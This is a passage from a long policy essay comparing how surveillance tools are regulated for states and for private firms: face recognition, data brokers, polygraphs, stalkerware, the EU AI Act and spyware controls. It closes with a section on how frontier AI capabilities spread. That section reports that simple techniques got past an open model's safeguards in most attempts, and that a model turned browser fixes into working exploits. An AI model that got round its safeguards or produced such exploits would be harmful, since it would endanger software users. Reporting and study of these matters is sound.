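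Kind did not appeal. In a post on the OAIC site, she described the ruling as a useful case study "rather than a green light" for other retailers. But Margarita Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, argues in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that a firm will now need only a story about risk, backed by its staff's testimony, to make consent optional.

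That seems too strong, since the tribunal demanded objective grounds for the belief and looked at how Bunnings had weighed other options. But the worry is partly justified, because the firm chooses the technology, records the incidents and supplies most of the evidence that the technology works. Even with an outside evaluator and a regulator watching, New Zealand's supermarket trial produced an uncertain estimate.

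The regulator responded on 29 July 2026 with a new guide to assessing the privacy risks of face recognition. The guide says that "necessary" means more than helpful, desirable or convenient. A firm must consider whether a less intrusive method could be practical and effective, and explain why if it rejects one. A firm cannot reject a method just for being somewhat less effective. The regulator also expects firms to keep measuring whether the system works, so a belief that was reasonable at the start may not stay reasonable.

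In August 2025 Kind found that the retailer Kmart had also broken the law, in 28 stores (OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025)). The tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, according to the OAIC. Kmart's stores do not sell racks of axes, so the case should test how widely the earlier reasoning applies.

Bunnings arguably faced harder questions than the Met did in London, because the tribunal examined whether its scanning was proportionate, which nobody asked the High Court to decide. But the orders in the Bunnings case included no fine and no payment to the people it had scanned, who probably numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

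### Where the state answers for less

Some laws bind private users but not the state. Illinois's biometric law, which the ACLU used against Clearview, exempts state and local agencies and contractors working for them. Australia's consent rule has a separate exception for enforcement bodies. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which TransUnion had to pay damages, lets people see and dispute their credit files, but no similar federal law lets them see and dispute their appearance in police face-recognition searches. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for five years, a penalty that few police forces have faced.

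People who sue American officials also face defences that a shop cannot raise. Under *qualified immunity*, an official owes damages only if she violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. People harmed by a new technology may therefore lose because no earlier case is similar enough to have established the right. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so one officer's mistake may not be enough.

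Secrecy can defeat a case before a court considers its merits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they expected it to pick up their own calls. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to, and only the government knew whether it had. When Ramirez sued TransUnion, a court could at least make the company produce its records.

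Even so, a suit against the state can change official practice as well as win money. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition wrongly linked him to a shoplifter on a store's security video. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, a rule that also protected people who had never sued.

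Private users are less accountable than the state with respect to public records and constitutional rights, but often not on damages and consent. Comparing them separately also misses the cases where they work together. Accountability is weakest when they do so and each can point to the rules that apply to the other.

### Buying what would otherwise take a warrant

Government purchases of personal data are the clearest example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his mobile network without a warrant. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a week or more of such records.

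An agency can buy similar information. A phone app, such as a weather app or a game, records the phone's position along with an advertising identifier, a code that lets marketers recognise the device. The app's maker sells the records to a data broker, which pools them with records from thousands of other apps. An agency that subscribes can draw a shape around a building on a map, list the devices that were inside, and trace where one of them went before and after. The records carry no names, but it is not hard to work out who owns a device that spends every night at the same house.

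Federal law has a similar gap for phone and internet companies. It generally bars them from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give private parties records other than the content of messages. A broker can therefore obtain records that the government would generally need legal process to get from the companies, and then sell them.

Federal agencies have used this route. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data on sale. Its analysts had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years, which suggests some restraint. The NSA confirmed in a letter published in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet use, but not the content of their communications. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's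 inspector general found that three of the department's agencies broke privacy rules when buying location data.

Agencies that buy location data argue that they use no compulsion, and that it would be odd to deny American investigators something that advertisers and foreign governments can buy. But the phone's owner, who may have agreed to share her location with a weather app, had no say in the later sale. The fact that others can buy the data is a good reason to restrict all buyers, but a weaker reason to exempt the government, because an advertiser who learns where someone sleeps cannot arrest her.

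The Federal Trade Commission has acted against data brokers. Its order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold location data to government customers, banned most sales of sensitive location data. The order made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses, so the government can still buy some of this data.

Congress came close to closing the gap with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to demand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, over the Biden administration's objection that it would deny agencies information their adversaries could still buy. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later that year, Montana became the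 first state to pass a law of this kind. It applies to Montana's own agencies, but a state cannot impose the same limit on the NSA or the FBI.

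## Rules that have limited private use

Montana's law restricts state agencies but not private buyers. American lawmakers have also done the reverse, most clearly when they barred private users but not agencies from using lie detectors. That ban offers a rare chance to compare private use before and after a prohibition.

### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner treats stronger reactions as signs of lying, but honest people who are nervous react too. In a hypothetical shop, suppose that 5% of the staff steal and that the test flags 85% of the thieves and 15% of everyone else. About 77% of the people who failed would be honest. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that there was little scientific support for using polygraphs to screen job applicants.

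Employers used the polygraph anyway. PolicyRisk's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA)* gives an estimate of 2 million workplace tests a year before the law changed, or roughly one for every 45 private-sector jobs. The American Polygraph Association (1988), the examiners' trade body, traced the new law to more than 25 years of bills and hearings. During that time, opponents in Congress objected sometimes to private testing and sometimes to testing by intelligence agencies, but Congress restricted only private testing.

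The Employee Polygraph Protection Act took effect on 27 December 1988. It bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, asking about the results of an earlier one, or punishing anyone for refusing, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The department can impose a penalty of up to $26,262, and workers can sue. Guard companies and drug firms may still test some applicants. Any firm that follows strict rules may test an employee whom it reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific loss, such as a theft.

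Federal, state and local governments are exempt from the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. The federal government may also test the staff of its intelligence contractors, according to J. J. Keller's *Fact Sheet 36 Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, but the contractors themselves have no general exemption. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that ran a Navy mailroom and had asked its staff to take polygraph tests after someone tampered with the mail.

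PolicyRisk says the Act effectively ended routine private testing. It gives no count for later years, so it is uncertain how much testing fell. A large fall is plausible because an employer can't test people without their knowledge, and each person it asks has a reason to complain.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also covers devices such as voice stress analysers, so employers cannot avoid it by switching machines (UpCounsel's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*). But the federal regulations exclude written "honesty tests", which ask applicants about their attitudes to theft, and employers could turn to those instead. The use of software in hiring has reopened the question of what counts as a lie detector. In 2024 a federal judge let an applicant sue the pharmacy chain CVS under Massachusetts's own lie-detector law, over video interviews that software had allegedly scored for traits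 such as integrity.

### Covert listening devices and stalkerware

The federal ban on covert interception devices, passed in 1968, also leaves the state with the tool but has had much less visible effect. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for making, selling, possessing or shipping a device that the person knows is "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Phone and internet providers are exempt, and so are American governments and their contractors, when they act in the normal course of their work. The exemption does not mention foreign governments.

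The phrase "primarily useful" lets a seller argue that its product has an innocent main use, such as helping parents monitor a child's phone. A separate clause on advertising narrows that gap by covering any device, even an ordinary one, if the advertisement promotes it for secret interception.

*Stalkerware* is software that one person hides on another's phone or computer to read their messages and follow their activity. It gives jealous partners a crude version of what agencies buy from commercial surveillance vendors. These partners need no exploit because they can pick up the phone and install the software themselves. Bryan Fleming sold one such program, pcTattletale, from Michigan. Smalley reported in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that Fleming had promoted it in a YouTube video for use on a spouse suspected of lying. His website advertised how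 easily customers could use the program illegally, though it also told them not to break the law.

Federal investigators began looking at more than 100 stalkerware companies in June 2021. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026, and a judge fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond the day he had already served. According to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, archived pages show his site offering such software since at least 2008, and his lawyer said he had not known it was illegal until his arrest in December 2022. The business stayed open until May 2024, when it closed after a hacker broke into its servers and published its data.

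A law deters little if a seller can openly break it for over a decade without hearing of it. The Federal Trade Commission's penalties against some stalkerware firms may have deterred more. But the main difference from the polygraph law is probably that a worker knows when her boss has asked her to take a test, while a woman whose husband has hidden software on her phone may never find out. The seller may also be in another country.

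### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act included a ban on social scoring that covered only systems used "by public authorities or on their behalf". ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, quoted that wording in its *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* and asked whether some organisations, such as credit bureaus, would get exemptions. Later that year the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, extended the ban to private actors, and the final law kept the change.

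The ban applies only when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to worse treatment, or be capable of it. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include examples involving private firms. An insurer may not use an AI system to set life insurance premiums from bank data on customers' spending when that data is irrelevant to eligibility. But a motor insurer may charge a customer more if a device in the car shows speeding, provided the increase is proportionate. A credit agency may score borrowers on income, expenses and debts, but not on unrelated personal characteristics.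 If a regulator investigates, the firm must show that its data is relevant and the treatment fair.

A European copy of Sesame Credit that used shopping habits to decide who must pay a hotel deposit would be at serious risk of failing this test. SafeRent's tenant score would probably pass, since a record of paying debts has some bearing on whether someone will pay rent. The score might still count as unjustified for a tenant whose voucher covers most of the rent, but a regulator would have to make that case.

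Under the guidelines, the ban can also apply when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, so the two cannot avoid responsibility by blaming each other. Involving a human decision-maker does not make the practice lawful if the score was important enough to the result.

A firm that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so a ban that applies to everyone may lead to fines only for private offenders.

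Nobody yet knows whether the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action on social scoring. It gives August 2025 as the start of enforcement, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. The confusion is understandable, because the rules on penalties took effect a year before the powers to investigate.

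National authorities were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had a contact point on the Commission's list (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Denmark moved faster than most. Its digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections on banned practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

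The ban's effect will be hard to measure even if it is enforced well. Few European companies ran anything like a general social score before the ban, so the absence of such scores afterwards could mean that the ban deterred firms or that they never wanted them.

### Where the EU binds the police but not the shop

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022) examined manipulative AI, social scoring and biometrics as areas where the draft put different duties on public and private users. The final Act removed the difference for social scoring but kept it for live face recognition.

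Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, they generally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. The limit does not cover a shop that scans every customer, unless the shop is acting for the police.

The usual reason for the difference is that the police can arrest people. But a shop's watchlist may rest on weaker evidence than a police one. In Europe, though, the GDPR restricts shops' use of face data. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers to find people whom courts had barred from its stores.

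The rule on predicting crime also depends on who is acting. It forbids AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in shootings is the sort of tool it targets. The analysis of crime prediction in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series explains that the rule covers the police and those working for them. It can also cover a firm doing delegated screening, such as a bank that must profile its customers for money laundering. A shop that predicts for its own purposes which customers will steal falls into neither group.

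The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in the ban. A police force could add another factor to the profile and claim that the ban no longer applies, although the Commission says the added factor must be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not apply to PredPol's map squares or CAP Index's address scores.

Older laws have so far produced more results against such tools than the new bans. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a reoffending tool it had used about 44,000 times a year, after an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Clearview more than €30 million and rejected its argument that the interests of crime-fighting customers justified its database. Collecting the fine is harder, because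 Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it. The AI Act now bans anyone from building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, but a regulator would have the same difficulty enforcing that ban against a company like Clearview.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates but left the bans already in force unchanged. The main delay was to the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

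| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, profile-based crime prediction, indiscriminate face scraping and most live police face recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
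| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row reflects another difference between public and private users. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model indefinitely without meeting the duties, but a benefits office could not do the same with an old fraud model.

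### Portland's ban and Illinois's consent rule

Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances on face recognition in September 2020. One stopped city agencies from using it. The other, in force since 1 January 2021, forbids private businesses to use it in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. People may still unlock their own phones with it, and a business may use it where another law requires it. Anyone harmed can sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

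No register showed which shops used the technology before the ordinance, so nobody can count how many stopped. A business can avoid the ordinance by operating outside the city limits.

Illinois allows private firms to use face recognition, but its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires them to give notice, get written consent first and publish a schedule for deleting the data (Heller 2026, *Biometrics In Retail*, a guide by a lawyer for retailers). People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they need not show any further harm, a requirement that later stopped most of TransUnion's victims in federal court.

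A consent requirement effectively bans shop watchlists, because a banned shoplifter will not sign a consent form. Texas and Washington generally exempt security uses, and many other states let a shop look for banned customers without consent. Illinois requires consent for security uses too.

Many lawsuits followed. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one over a feature that suggested names for faces in photographs. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, it shut the feature down worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The company cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason, so the Illinois law probably contributed to the decision. The ACLU used the same law to stop Clearview from serving most private customers.

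The law's penalties could also grow very large. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had staff scan a fingerprint to open their pay records. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the company estimated it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. An amendment in August 2024 limited damages to one award per person for repeated scans of the same kind. Under that limit, the company's maximum would have been $47.5 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

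Consent protects workers less than it seems to, because the Act lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job. A worker can refuse a fingerprint clock only by giving up the work. This is close to the coercion Hale described, and it is lawful once the worker signs. The Act exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy law, as well as state agencies.

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only the state can enforce it, whereas in Illinois any customer or employee could sue. Texas brought its first case in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, and settled it for $1.4 billion two years later. A public enforcer can win large sums, but for 13 years firms in Texas had little reason to fear the law.

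The best evidence that these local laws change behaviour comes from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. In December 2025 Ring began letting American owners label the faces of regular visitors, so that an alert could name the person at the door. Amazon did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, the places with strict biometric laws. Portland's ordinance may have had little effect on the city's corner shops, but it changed what Amazon offered there.

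### New Zealand's conditions

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code allows an organisation to use face recognition only if it first meets certain conditions. The code came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. It applies to companies and most public agencies.

Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must establish that the system will achieve a lawful purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the benefits outweigh the privacy risks. It must also adopt safeguards and tell people what it is doing. The code restricts some uses more tightly, including systems that infer people's emotions or sort them by ethnicity. Organisations often can't know whether a system works until they try it, so the code allows a trial to gather evidence of effectiveness while the other duties apply.

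The Privacy Commissioner handles complaints and can order an organisation to change its practice. People can also seek damages from the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The Commissioner cannot fine a firm for breaking the code, and the maximum fine for ignoring an order is NZ$10,000, which is trivial to a supermarket chain.

Since the code began, face recognition in New Zealand has spread to more Bunnings stores and to Woolworths. The code is meant to make firms justify their cameras rather than to reduce the number of them, so this spread does not mean it has failed. By that standard, Woolworths' small, staged trial is a modest success and a large improvement on Foodstuffs' early and apparently unmeasured use.

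One weakness the code shares with Australia's Bunnings ruling is that the firm supplies most of the evidence about its own system. If no one audits the firm, it can appear to meet the conditions by submitting an optimistic estimate.

### Blacklists and sanctions for spyware firms

Trade controls target sellers instead of users. The United States has applied two main kinds to spyware. The Commerce Department's Entity List bars American companies from selling most technology to a listed firm without a licence, which the department usually refuses. Treasury sanctions go further by freezing the target's American assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it.

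The United States put NSO Group on its Entity List in November 2021. The listing frightened lenders and partners, though it did not stop any foreign government from buying Pegasus. In July 2022 L3Harris, the owner of Trenchant, dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and the next month NSO cut about 100 jobs. A group of American investors bought control of the company in October 2025.

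The Treasury sanctioned Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, in March 2024. The security firm Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers fall afterwards, then found new servers in use by that September. The sanctions made the business harder to run but also gave its owners a reason to hide it better. The operators had added layers of machines between their customers and the targets, which made the customers harder to identify.

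The controls also depend on who is in government. A 2023 executive order barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have abused. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a $2 million contract with the spyware firm Paragon, which the previous administration had paused for review under that order. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

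The Pall Mall Process covers more countries but with weaker obligations. Britain and France launched it in 2024 to curb the irresponsible spread of hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that 25 countries have signed, along with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. Israel, where NSO was founded, did not sign. A code of practice that followed in April 2025 asks governments to use such tools lawfully and precisely, to supervise those who use them, and to consider export controls and penalties for irresponsible sellers. The code is voluntary, so a state that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

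By late 2026, these measures had hurt particular companies more than the market. The DarkSword attacks showed that vendors still had customers in the winter of 2025–26. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Sergey Zelenyuk, the owner of the sanctioned Russian broker Operation Zero, had apparently founded another firm in the United Arab Emirates to evade sanctions. Listing a company also does nothing about tools that have already spread, and licensing rules did not stop criminals from using Coruna.

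### Which rules have measurable effects

| Rule | Whom it binds | Visible effect | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US polygraph act | Most private employers | Routine testing, once about 2 million a year, largely ended | Written honesty tests |
| US interception-device ban | Private makers, sellers and owners | Stalkerware convictions in 2014 and 2026 | Selling it as parental or staff monitoring |
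| EU social-scoring ban | Everyone | None measurable yet | Claiming that the data is relevant |
| Portland's ordinance | Businesses open to the public | Amazon withheld a product | Operating outside the city |
| Illinois's biometric law | Most private firms | Large settlements; products withdrawn or withheld | Making consent a condition of a job |
| New Zealand's code | Companies and most public agencies | Staged trials, while use grows | Optimistic evidence from the user |
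| US spyware controls | Those who trade with named firms | NSO lost a buyer; Predator use dipped | New companies and hidden ownership |

The polygraph act and the Illinois law have the clearest effects. Both regulate established companies with assets in the country, and both let the affected person sue. That person usually knows what happened, because an employer has to ask for the fingerprint or the test. Shoppers are less likely to notice face recognition, so enforcing the rest of a law depends heavily on signs and written notices.

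The type of rule seems to matter less than these conditions. The polygraph act and the interception-device ban both restrict private use but let the state keep the tool. The polygraph act largely ended a common practice, while the device ban did little to deter a man who advertised on YouTube. Illinois and Texas both require consent for many commercial uses, and private lawsuits explain much of the difference in how soon firms had to take the laws seriously.

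Judging rules by their measurable effects also favours bans on practices that are already widespread, because a ban that stops a practice from starting leaves no decline to measure. The EU's social-scoring ban may be valuable because it prevents the practice from starting, even if regulators never fine anyone under it. A fall in the use of one tool can also overstate the decline in the underlying practice. Employers who could no longer give applicants polygraph tests could still reject them for a bad score on a written honesty test, which the Act did not cover.

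## How frontier AI capabilities spread

Governments had polygraphs, plate readers and software exploits before most private firms did. With *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually have them first because they build them. Government agencies get access as customers and testers, and other people later get access by several routes, some of which the developers try to block.

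Even government testers depend on the developers. In the summer of 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the capabilities of leading models. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested non-public versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, but it had to reach them through a cloud service. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled.

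### When the supplier sets the terms

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement refusing to allow this.

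Amodei argued, in part, that agencies buy personal data without a warrant and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. In Amodei's view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto uses for good reasons can also do so for bad ones. But the bill that would have stopped agencies from buying such data had lapsed in the Senate, so the contract was one of the few limits left.

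The day after the statement, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

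### Routes out of an AI company

Most people use a frontier model through general release. They send a request, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answer. The *weights*, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, stay with the company. According to Zhang's master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer can still update the filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access or shut the system down after such a release.

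A company can also choose its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders of important software to give them a head start. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws with it, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers. By Anthropic's account, the head start was over within five months because the Chinese developer Z.ai had released a model with similar skills.

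Limited release also depends on the chosen customers keeping what they receive private. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files on a public forum.

Someone could also steal the weights, as Peter Williams stole Trenchant's exploits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the company's newest model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about three terabytes and fit on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways attackers could steal such files.

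A thief would get the whole model, without the monitoring that runs on the company's servers, but would not get the training data, the code or the staff who could build the next version. The thief would also need computers, since holding three terabytes in memory takes at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used for its tests.

### Copying a model from its answers

*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be done without stealing any files. The weaker model's developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains on the answers. This can pass on much of the stronger model's skill at the kinds of task in the questions. It doesn't pass on the weights, and it passes on little of what the stronger model declined to do. The developer also needs its own chips, engineers and base model.

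A company may be unable to distinguish accounts used to copy its model from those of ordinary customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in legitimate use.

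On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued a broader accusation. Their advisory accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

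The Chinese officials have a point, because developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones and the technique is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models, so the usual complaint is that a customer broke a contract, whereas Williams went to prison for taking files.

It is much harder to judge whether distillation is the main reason for the narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests a simpler explanation for Z.ai's latest model, that the company is very good at its work and has been building this series since 2021. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did poorly at writing exploits.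 That would make sense if American models rarely write exploits for strangers, since a developer copying them would then have few good examples. Only the developers' training records could show how much each factor contributed.

### Publishing the weights

An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Publishing them gives everyone, lawfully, what a thief would get by stealing them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital or firm can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a task, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study its internal workings.

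The developer gives up control permanently, because nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards offer limited protection even before anyone removes them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, refused most of the openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, though it is broadly consistent with the government's findings on GLM-5.2.

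A developer can still decide what to leave out of a model before publishing it. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). But British testers found that the model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The cut may still have made Kimi weaker than it would otherwise have been.

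Supporters of open weights say that cyber defenders need them too. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls the argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs far more AI specialists than a hospital does.

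### The same performance for less

Capabilities also spread because the price of a given level of performance falls. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures are based on list prices, and the real cost of running an open model depends on whose computers it runs on.

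In a closer comparison, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a low-priced American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. Price still matters commercially. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

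The fall in price can change who can afford an attack. Browser makers such as Mozilla publish the code of a security fix before every user has the update, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Operation Zero paid Williams about $160,000 for each stolen component. The products are very different, because his were built for secret use against protected phones, while the Firefox exploits stop working once people update. But a criminal who only wants to attack people before they update no longer needs a broker.

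### How far behind the open models are

The best-measured diffusion lag in AI is the time open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed models. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months. They differ mostly because testers measure different skills, use different tests and count from different dates.

CAISI treats the problem like an exam that many students sit. It gives different models the same tasks and estimates each model's ability, θ, together with each task's difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is then

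1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI converts the abilities into points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The scale works like a lender's scorecard, but doubling the odds takes about 120 points instead of the 20 in the lender's example.

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds of solving any given task, so it should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model would solve it half the time. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model matched American models that were only about two months old.

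Developers' own figures tend to overstate their models' abilities, partly because public test questions can leak into training data. CAISI's software engineering results show how much this might matter. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a well-known public benchmark, but they scored 42% and 60% on a private one that CAISI built. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as better than Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6. The private test's questions could not have leaked in the same way, though the test may also measure a different skill.

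Epoch AI finds a shorter lag using a general index that combines many benchmarks. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index (Epoch AI), slightly more than in October 2025 (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). These estimates are less precise than they look. The uncertainty range for one open model, GLM-5.1, spans 9.5 points, more than the average gap. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 of GPT-5, which was eight months older. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would probably have been matched to a newer model, and its estimated lag would have been shorter.

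The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first public closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows between releases and drops at each new one. If leading open models each arrived 64 days behind and 100 days apart, the average lag would be 114 days, nearly twice the lag on release day. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

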